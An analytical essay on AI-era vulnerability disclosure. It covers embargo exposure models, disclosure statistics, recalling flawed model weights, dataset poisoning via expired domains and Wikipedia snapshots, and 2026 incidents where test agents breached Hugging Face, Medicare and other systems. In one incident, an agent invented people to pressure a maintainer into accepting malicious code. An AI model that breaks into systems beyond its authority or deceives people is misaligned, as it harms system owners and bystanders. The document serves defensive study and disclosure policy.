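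Penetration testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 real but already known or duplicated, and one wrong. These results are good, but Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with their verified reports, which excludes the projects with the least help. A project that leaves the scanner still receives reports under the ordinary policy. Maintainers can therefore choose how many unchecked findings they get, but they cannot opt out of having their code searched.

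It would be hard to let maintainers opt out of reports entirely, because a flaw endangers users whether or not the maintainer wants to hear about it. But a company that sends maintainers unrequested work can reasonably be expected to help with it. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to help maintainers sort the reports they receive and fix the flaws. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to Lightwell, a commercial service whose premium version fixes the exact package versions its customers run. Lightwell coordinates its fixes with the original projects, so some of that work should reach everyone, but its customers decide which packages come first.

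## Does secrecy still give time for a repair?

Advocates of early publication expect somebody else to find the same flaw soon, and a repair to come faster when more people can work on it. Defenders of embargoes expect most flaws to stay undiscovered for months, doubt that readers of a public report will write many patches, and expect attackers to start within a day or so of publication. All of these predictions can be measured, but so far some have been measured much better than others.

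### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a finder reports a flaw privately and the maintainers need R days to release a repair. Attackers don't know about the flaw at first, but they find it at a constant rate λ per day. The probability that they have found it by day t is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up that probability over the R days gives the expected number of days on which attackers know about the flaw and users have no repair:

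E = R − (1 − e^(−λR)) / λ

The rate λ is easier to picture as a half-life, the time by which attackers have a 50% chance of having found the flaw. The half-life is 0.693/λ.

If the maintainers work in public instead, attackers only need time to build an attack. The inputs in this table are invented.

| How the maintainers work | Days to repair | When attackers learn of the flaw | Expected days of exposure |
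|---|---|---|---|
| Privately | 60 | Half-life of 365 days | 3.3 |
| Privately | 60 | Half-life of 30 days | 27.5 |
| Privately | 20 | Half-life of 30 days | 4.0 |
| Publicly | 20 | Attacks begin after one day | 19 |

If publication cuts the repair from 60 days to 20, secrecy is better only if the half-life is longer than about 51 days. If the repair took 60 days either way, publication would expose users for 59 days, and secrecy would be better even if attackers typically found the flaw within a week. So advocates of openness have to show both that rediscovery is common and that public repairs are much faster.

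Private repairs also benefit a lot from speed. When rediscovery is slow, exposure is roughly λR²/2, so halving the repair time R cuts exposure to about a quarter.

The model omits the number of attackers, which can rise sharply after publication. At a half-life of 30 days, publication leaves 19 days of exposure and secrecy leaves 27.5, but publication is still worse if an average day of exposure is more than about one and a half times as dangerous after publication as under secrecy. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that flaws are rediscovered at a constant rate. If many people try a new AI model in the same week, they may find the same flaws then, before most of the repair is done.

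The model also ends when the repair is released, although many users install it late. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a patch for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Late installation hurts users under both policies, so it probably changes the total harm more than the ranking of the two policies.

### How often others find the same flaw

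The best-known estimate of rediscovery, published in 2017 by RAND, a US research organisation, is that other people find about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. At a constant rate, that is a half-life of nearly 12 years, and a 60-day repair would expose users for about seven hours on average. If that rate still held, there would be little reason to give up embargoes. But in 2017 finding such flaws took skilled people a lot of work, and the holders may have kept the flaws that were hardest to find.

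Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for flaws found with AI. Kernel developers report seeing duplicates within days, and Akrites' technology chief puts duplicates at about 30% of the reports he has received, but neither gives the number of days between one report and the next. A duplicate from another honest finder only suggests that an attacker could have found the flaw too; it doesn't expose anyone.

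Secrecy is also less likely to last if a program has few flaws, because two people who search it will often find the same ones. Lbath and colleagues found no sign that flaws are running out. In code they could date, severe bugs at least ten years old were discovered after June 2026 at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025. If many flaws remain, any particular one should be harder to rediscover, unless similar AI models tend to find the same flaws first.

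But more people are searching for vulnerabilities. Public vulnerability records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025, and 70% of the credits went to people or teams with no earlier credit.

Attackers can also get strong tools, but only after a delay. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Lbath and colleagues estimate from twelve security benchmarks that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months. A delay of four to eight months is longer than most embargoes. A flaw that only a restricted model can find may therefore stay secret long enough for a repair, but there is no such delay for a flaw found with a public model, because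 attackers can use that model too.

#### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP vulnerabilities called PHP2Shell are a rare case in which outsiders can compare the repair with the attacks. *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Calif and researchers at OpenAI found the same exploitable vulnerability on 11 August. This is weak evidence of independent rediscovery, because both parties worked in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme with its tools. Another company, Wiz, later found a vulnerability on its own. Tom's Hardware describes it as an additional vulnerability, but Lbath and colleagues write that three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks.

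Calif sent its reports on 24 August, and the repair came out 58 days later, on 21 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, a decoy server run by Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. The attacker may have found them independently or through a leak, but the attempt came before the known leak, which appeared on the forum Hacker News on 20 October.

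Four days out of 58 is close to the 3.3 days in the model's slow case. But one flaw is not enough to establish a rate, and someone may have attacked earlier without touching one of Amazon's decoys. The early attempts also might not have worked on real systems.

The case gives a better idea of what happens at publication. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. The number reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions. One person can make many attempts, so these figures don't show how many attackers there were. Even so, they suggest that a day after publication is worse than a day on which only a few people know.

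### What a decade of public records shows

Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US standards institute NIST, checked common predictions about AI and vulnerabilities against public data. They collected 503 statements from AI companies, maintainers, government agencies and researchers, and compared them with more than 300,000 CVE records, the histories of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, and lists of known attacks. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

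The number of vulnerabilities has grown, with 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026 compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 count already exceeds the forecast of 70,135 for the whole year. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool, so nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI.

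#### Repair times

Repairs have not become noticeably slower or faster overall. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to repair them. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to release a repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 repaired flaws.

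Repairs to Google's Chrome browser have become somewhat faster. The median repair time for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system with finding the bug, it was 16 to 26 days. These reports may include better proof or concern bugs that are easier to repair, so the difference doesn't show that AI involvement speeds up repairs.

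Such medians include only repaired flaws. Lbath and colleagues also calculated how many reports led to a repair, and found large differences between programmes.

| Programme | How the reports reach the owner | Period | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing for open-source projects | Built into the owner's own work | Within 90 days, data to 2021 | 71% |
| Project Zero | Selected reports | 2019 to 2021 | 93% |
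| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | To October 2026 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI bug-finding system | Selected reports | To February 2026 | 58% |
| syzbot, automated testing for the Linux kernel | In bulk | Within 90 days, 2019 to 2023 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | In bulk | To November 2026 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | To November 2026 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI agent, on HackerOne | In bulk | To June 2025 | 12% |
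| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | To November 2026 | 5% |

The repair rates of 71% for OSS-Fuzz and 5 to 26% for bulk reports are not fully comparable. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot count repairs within 90 days of each report, while Anthropic's totals include reports that maintainers had only just received. The programmes also differ in how serious and reliable their reports are, and Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to the delivery method alone.

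The syzbot figure is useful to both sides of the embargo debate. It dates from before AI models found many bugs, so low repair rates for bulk reports are not new. Syzbot lists its findings on a public dashboard, yet kernel developers repaired only about a quarter of them within 90 days. Many of these bugs may not have been urgent, but publishing a report evidently does not ensure that somebody repairs the bug. Low repair rates also weaken the case for embargoes, because attackers can keep looking for a flaw while its report sits in a queue.

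#### Attack times

CISA lists a vulnerability as exploited once it has reliable evidence of an attack. If we count only flaws that reached the list within 90 days of getting a CVE record, the median wait has ranged between 2 and 5 days since 2022, depending on the year. Each year, 24% to 30% of these flaws were already on the list by the day their record appeared, and that share shows no trend. Public attack code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, slightly later than the median of 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

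This is evidence against the claim that AI has already made attacks much faster. Mandiant, a security company, does report that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to minus 7 days in 2025, so on average the first attack came before the patch. But the average had already fallen to 5 days by 2023, before AI models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

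Laboratory tests are more worrying than the records. Mythos Preview wrote attacks on browser engines within hours of a public patch, and GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information public at the time of each release. Lbath and colleagues suggest that attackers may not yet use such tools on a large scale, or may use them in ways the lists don't capture.

CISA's dates don't measure rediscovery, though. The delay is counted from the day the public record appears, and most vulnerabilities never enter the list. The steady delay of 2 to 5 days suggests that publication is about as dangerous as it was in 2022, but it cannot show whether attackers find flaws sooner during an embargo. The share of flaws listed by the day of the record, which has not risen, is a closer measure, since attackers must have known about those flaws before the public did or almost as soon.

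### What happened when large firms got Mythos first

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used Project Glasswing to study what happens when defenders get a strong model before attackers do. The treated group is the twelve launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Anthropic itself, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models. Mosk counted the vulnerabilities published each month for each firm from October 2025 to September 2026, and compared how the counts changed in the two groups.

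Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. The same comparison with the launch date set one year earlier showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40%, though this estimate is less certain. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June, so it misses the months when the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose most. The Glasswing firms could also use Anthropic's public models, which the Chinese firms could not. When Mosk allowed for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the estimated effect of Mythos fell to about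 60%.

#### Repairs and attacks at these firms

Repairs did not slow noticeably, at least for the flaws that became public. Mosk followed 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors and found that the Glasswing firms became no slower at fixing them than other vendors. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams had no access to the model, still shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities in a median of one day.

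The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the vulnerability fell from 75 days to 22 at the Glasswing firms. Periods of secrecy may have become much shorter, but they may still be longer than the measured time, because a firm that finds its own flaw may reserve the identifier only when the fix is ready.

These data also leave out flaws that are still waiting for a repair. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The shortage of staff may show up in the backlog of unrepaired flaws instead.

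Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, a decline Mosk calls "suggestive rather than established". It fell mostly because more vulnerabilities were published, since the number exploited did not change noticeably relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The counts are small, so a moderate rise or fall could have gone undetected.

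This gives defenders of embargoes some support. Mosk found no increase in the number of vulnerabilities already under attack when the firms published them, as we would expect if attackers had been rediscovering the same flaws during the repairs. Mosk also found no clear fall, which we would expect if the firms were finding flaws that attackers were about to use. But Mosk points out that attackers had probably prepared most of those months' attacks before the launch.

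The result also comes from a period when attackers had no access to Mythos. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, near the end of the study or after it, depending on the comparison. The study therefore supports keeping a flaw private while attackers have weaker tools, but it provides much less evidence about what happens once they have similar ones.

### Do these results apply to volunteers and registries?

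Most of the reassuring figures come from organisations with paid security teams. We can infer little from Chrome's 36 to 45 days about a model-loading library with two maintainers. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, is the only Glasswing member that resembles a community. It published 8.9 vulnerabilities a month before the launch, 13 in April and May, and 9.5 from June to September. Google's figure rose from 70 to 671 over the same periods. The Linux Foundation's projects may have found fewer flaws or been unable to process them, or the CVE records may attribute many of their flaws to somebody else.

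PHP shows how long a repair can take when a widely used project has few staff. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The PHP team had known about the underlying fault for two years but had not considered it an immediate danger. They also had trouble agreeing on a repair that would keep third-party extensions working. More outside help might have helped them agree sooner, but it might equally have led an attacker to the exploit before Calif found it.

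After the repair, 73% of PHP installations were still on versions without active support. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that CISA has since listed both flaws as exploited, although no breach of a named victim had become public. The length of the embargo may have mattered less to owners of old installations than whether anyone offered them a patch they could install.

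A small project may attract fewer searchers, which favours secrecy, but its repairs may also take longer. In the model, a flaw with a half-life of a year and a repair time of 180 days exposes users for about 27.5 days, the same as a flaw with a half-life of a month and a repair time of 60 days. These inputs are invented too. A volunteer project therefore can't assume that an obscure flaw is safe to leave in a queue.

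Bug hunters may also be moving towards less protected code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported an estimated 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the shift is real, some of the work that large firms no longer need from outsiders will go to projects with fewer people to handle it.

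Attack data are also poorer for small projects. Among exploited vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026, CISA listed 72% of those in the Glasswing firms' products but 16% of those from the thousands of vendors outside Mosk's named groups. The first evidence of an attack came a median of 17 days after publication for these vendors, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. Attackers may take longer to reach less common software, or fewer people may be watching for attacks on it. Either way, the 2 to 5 days in CISA's list apply mostly to well-known products.

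These studies are even harder to apply to registries. Rediscovery hardly matters for a malicious upload, because its author already knows what it does. A model or agent skill with an unintentional security hole may never get a CVE identifier, and neither study reports separate figures for such components, so it is safest to treat their repair times as unknown.

### The measurement that would settle the dispute

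The missing number is the rate at which other people find a flaw while it is still private. Coordinators could measure it by recording the date of every report, including duplicates, until the repair comes out. For each flaw, they would count the days until the first independent rediscovery or, if there was none, until publication. The rate would be the number of rediscoveries divided by the total days counted. If there were 100 rediscoveries over 60,000 days, the half-life would be about 416 days.

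The coordinators would need to separate flaws found with public AI models from those found with restricted models or by hand, and flaws in popular projects from those in obscure ones. They should also exclude finders who had shared information or worked in the same programme, as Calif and OpenAI had. CERT/CC's VINCE and Akrites are well placed to collect the dates because they receive reports from many finders. Anthropic's public ledger of hashes could also help because it establishes a date for each finding that others may later report.

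Duplicate reports from honest researchers would still be only a proxy for how often attackers find the same flaws. After a flaw is published, operators of decoy servers could search their stored traffic for earlier attempts to use it. The dates of those attempts would give a lower bound on how often attackers found the flaw first.

Testing whether openness speeds up repairs would take an experiment. Projects that agreed to take part could randomly assign their less serious flaws to public or private handling and compare repair times, keeping unrepaired flaws in the comparison. The results might not hold for the most dangerous flaws, which few maintainers would agree to publish at random.

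## Can anyone repair a model or dataset that has been copied?

Keeping a flaw private until the repair is ready makes sense only if the repair will reach the people at risk. A web browser checks for updates automatically, so most of its users eventually get them. But when someone has downloaded a model's weights, usually no program on their computer checks whether the developer has since corrected them.

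### Why a correction does not reach the copies

A developer can upload corrected weights under the same name, and a program that requests the model by name may get them at its next download. But programmers who follow Unit 42's advice and request one exact version don't get the correction until they change the version by hand. People who have stored their own copy of the weights also have to replace it by hand.

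Altered copies are harder to correct. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, changes the numbers that make up the model, and the result usually has a new name. If the original file contained a hostile command, the author of the fine-tuned model can remove it by saving the numbers in a format that can't hold commands. If the fault is in the numbers themselves, such as a hidden behavior set off by a trigger phrase, the author may have to redo the fine-tuning on the corrected original.

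Other copies lose the record of where they came from. People convert weights to run on other software, or merge models by combining the weights of two or more. The resulting files don't match the original's fingerprint. Hugging Face has a tag for naming an upload's base model, but it helps only if the uploader fills it in.

### Where flagged models end up

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's security scanner had flagged by January 2026. Hugging Face uses the scanner's results. The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name, followed base-model tags to find fine-tuned versions, and searched the code of Hugging Face's Spaces.

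| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 apps |

The GitHub figures include a lot of harmless use. The model with the most references, 976 in 350 projects, is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A name in the code also doesn't prove that anybody runs the model, and a scanner can be wrong. But the search missed private projects and programs that assemble the name while they run.

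One model that classifies text as positive or negative appeared in 449 projects and 82 Spaces. The scanner had flagged it because its file could run commands when opened. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which used the safer format. The scanner had not checked most of the 24, so a developer who chose one of them would probably have seen no warning.

The researchers then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. In the patterns they extracted, they found no code that checked a model's fingerprint or origin before loading it. For the most common frameworks, 553 of the 554 cases they checked loaded the model in a way that would expose the flagged weakness. Of these, 533 involved unsafe file loading. In 261 of those, the programmer had omitted or switched off a safeguard the library offered, and the other 272 used functions that had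 none. Stricter defaults could therefore help with about half of the unsafe loading cases, but the rest need a safeguard that does not exist yet.

The study shows that thousands of projects still refer to models with a public warning, but it can't show whether warnings work. It did not compare use before and after a warning, and a developer who removed a model because of one would not appear in the count. The 78% of flagged models without a GitHub reference don't prove that warnings succeed, since most of them may never have had many users.

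### What the people around a copy can still do

A corrected version is still worth releasing because it protects new users and gives existing ones a replacement. A public warning can reach people whom the developer doesn't know. When attackers put hidden cryptocurrency miners into releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, its users noticed and worked out the problem in a public thread. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that the thread drew more than 150 interactions and that other projects warned their own developers. A model that people download once and forget may not have an active community to find problems and spread warnings.

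The loading library is a more promising place for a warning, because the user has to run it anyway. Nguyen and colleagues found that many frameworks rely on the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models. If those functions checked a list of flagged models, developers would see a warning when they downloaded one. Package managers already have such tools, including npm audit for JavaScript, but the researchers found no equivalent for models.

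If the library blocks a model by name, it will miss renamed copies. Blocking by the file's hash catches those but misses converted copies. If the danger lies in commands within the file, the library can catch both kinds of copy by refusing every file that contains commands.

Developers can also publish signed lists of hashes, one for genuine files and another for known bad ones. The signature lets users check that a list comes from the developer. A match with the first list is good evidence that a file is genuine, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it isn't, since converting a genuine file to another format also changes its hash.

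Finally, somebody can write to the users. They could find them through the hub's list of accounts or the GitHub search that the researchers ran. Writing to 449 projects about the text classifier would be tedious by hand but easy to automate, provided that a person checks the message first.

### Poisoning a dataset that people download for themselves

Some of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that domain names expire when their owners stop paying. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the pictures at its addresses for everyone who downloads the dataset later. The list does not change, so its maintainers may not notice.

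The researchers estimated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images from a list of about 400 million, for $60. In a private test, they replaced only 1,000 images and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought expired domains and answered every request with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks in two datasets and found none.

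Their other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of itself on a fixed schedule. An attacker who predicts when the software will copy an article can insert false text just beforehand. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the false text stays in the copy even after they correct the live page. The researchers, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia did not limit or ban the account.

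#### How the researchers disclosed the attacks

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets in their study and suggested publishing a hash of every image, so that users could discard any that had changed. The maintainers of six datasets did so. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the downloads they observed. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem before the paper came out. The paper suggests copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted moderators correct it, but does not report whether Wikimedia adopted either.

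This was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it worked partly because a few maintainers and one tool served most users. But users have a strong incentive to leave the hash check off, because it discards every image that has changed. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures.

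The practice of publishing hashes did not spread to newer datasets either. A later version of the paper lists three large datasets that were released without hashes after the paper first appeared. Hashes also can't repair a model already trained on a poisoned copy.

### LAION-5B and the copies that remained

LAION, a non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset, including the images, had such material unless they had taken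 extraordinary measures. They could therefore be breaking the law.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers reported the image addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, which could work to have the pictures removed. Removal would protect later users of the list of addresses, because the links would be dead, but it would not affect copies people already have.

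LAION (2024) says it learned of Stanford's report from Bloomberg a day before it came out. LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It complains that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months without warning it in time. The complaint seems fair, because LAION needed at most a day to withdraw the datasets and could have done so before the publicity if it had been given short private notice. But holding the report back until the dataset was repaired would have been a mistake, because the cleaned version took eight months and people would have gone on downloading the old one.

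The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations gave LAION hashes of known abuse images, and LAION compared them with the hashes it had computed for its own dataset after the poisoning study. This let it remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. That number is an upper limit on the illegal images known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead.

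LAION also gave people who hold old copies a way to clean them. Holders can compare their list with LAION's new one and delete every entry that is missing from it. LAION removed about 65 million entries, most of them only because its filters rated them as suspicious, so the comparison does not reveal which few were illegal. Each holder still has to hear about this method and carry it out, and LAION cannot tell how many have done so.

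#### The models trained on it

Cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. Thiel's report recommended that distributors withdraw those models "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when the company Runway removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a Berkeley researcher had asked Runway about the model a few days earlier. Runway said the removal was a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

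The Stable Diffusion v1.5 weights are still easy to find. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one user's upload as a mirror of Runway's page, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes another as an archival copy. According to Hugging Face's *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, a third user converted weights from a mirror to a different format. Anyone who wanted to recall the model would have to find the copies one by one, and the converted file would not match a list of the original hashes.

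Announcing a removal can lead people to make more copies. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would ban models of real people, it gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media found that users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. A registry that has to remove a dangerous model should do so before announcing or explaining the decision.

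### Publishing when no repair will arrive

If no repair can reach the copies, an embargo has no natural end. The finder must either warn users, which also informs attackers, or stay silent and leave users unaware of the problem. The choice is easy for a malicious upload such as the fake OpenAI model. It was also fairly easy for LAION-5B, because the material harmed the children in the pictures whether or not an attacker ever used the dataset.

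For a flaw that attackers have yet to discover, the answer depends on how many users will act on a warning. The earlier model of exposure still applies, with λ as the rate at which attackers find the flaw, but silence now lasts for the L days that people use the copied model instead of the R days of a repair. If the finder publishes, a share s of the users stop using the model at once, and attackers reach the others after a day. Publication then gives less exposure if

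(1 − s)(L − 1) < L − (1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

For a model that people use for two years, this gives the following results.

| Half-life of the secret | Expected exposure under silence | Share of users who must act on a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 41 days | 94% |
| 1 year | 335 days | 54% |
| 30 days | 687 days | 6% |

A warning that most people ignore can still be worthwhile if attackers would soon find the flaw anyway. If they would probably take years, silence is better unless nearly everyone acts on the warning. The share of users who must act is higher in practice than in the table, because publication attracts more attackers and some users need weeks to switch. Nobody yet knows what share of users do act, but a before-and-after study of warnings would measure it.

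#### A jailbreak of an open-weight model

Suppose a finder discovers a prompt that makes Heron, an invented open-weight model, write working malware. Heron's developer can train the next version to refuse, but anyone with a copy of the old weights can still use the prompt in 90 days or in five years. Such fixes are also hard to find. In a sample of 753 online discussions about AI security, Nguyen, Le and Babar found that solutions to problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect.

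A company that uses Heron in a public chatbot can respond to a warning by adding a filter or switching to another model. Warning everyone who runs Heron would do little good, since a person who wants malware from their own copy is the attacker. The finder should therefore tell Heron's developer, the services that host the model and any companies known to offer it to the public, along with the developers of other models on which the prompt works. After a short fixed period, the finder can publish a warning that lists the affected versions and what operators should do, but leaves out the prompt and the idea behind it.

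The prompt may have to stay private for as long as people use the old weights. Outside researchers then cannot check the claim unless the finder gives them access. Secrecy also protects less than it would for a hosted model, since anyone with the weights and some skill can train the refusals away without knowing the prompt. If that training costs little, or if other people keep finding the same trick, the finder gains little by withholding the prompt and might as well let researchers study it in public. If the prompt gives unskilled people something dangerous that they could not otherwise get, the finder should keep it private even though the copies will not be repaired.

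## Who must be told when an AI developer's own agent does the damage?

A finder who warns people about a flawed model has usually done them no harm. In 2026, though, several organisations learned that AI agents they were running had broken into other people's systems or tried to deceive strangers. Such an organisation is like a finder in that its agent has discovered a weakness that somebody else needs to repair. But it also has an incident to report and a reputation to protect, and it may hold the only complete record of what the agent did. An embargo ordinarily gives the owner time to repair the system, but if the owner hasn't heard about the break-in, keeping the weakness secret mainly protects the organisation that ran the agent.

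### Four incidents and their dates

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model had powered it. The company advised users to replace their access tokens, promised to contact affected parties directly, and reported the attack to the police.

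OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice.

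The two companies might have made the connection on 17 July. Hugging Face later reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation, but its public notice gave no server names or accounts that other companies could search for in their logs. A company that doesn't know who is behind an incident may have good reasons to keep such details out of a blog post, but it could still send them privately to the large AI developers when it suspects an AI agent.

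Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

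The next case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the capabilities of AI models, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Over the previous three days, an agent had proposed malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI told GitHub before publishing its account.

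The longest delay between discovery and notice came in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The government announced the breach on 24 September.

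| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the agent identified it | When it told the affected party | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still to reach | 30 July |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication | After AISI had told GitHub |
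| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

The OpenAI agent's Medicare breach may not be the only such incident. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems.

### Where the time went

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained mainly about the wait for OpenAI's email in the Medicare case. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send it after discovering the agent's visit, which is hard to justify, but the visit had already gone unnoticed for up to 54 days. In Anthropic's oldest case, the company took roughly three months to discover the incident and another three days to give notice. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A legal deadline that starts when a company knows about an incident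 would therefore have made a large difference only in the Medicare case.

In the other cases, reading the logs sooner would have helped more. Anthropic found three breaches within a day of starting to look. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach during a wider review, started partly because of Hugging Face. That review covered billions of runs, so it could hardly have finished in a day. But both companies already held the evidence, and the victims mostly had no other warning. Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the agent.

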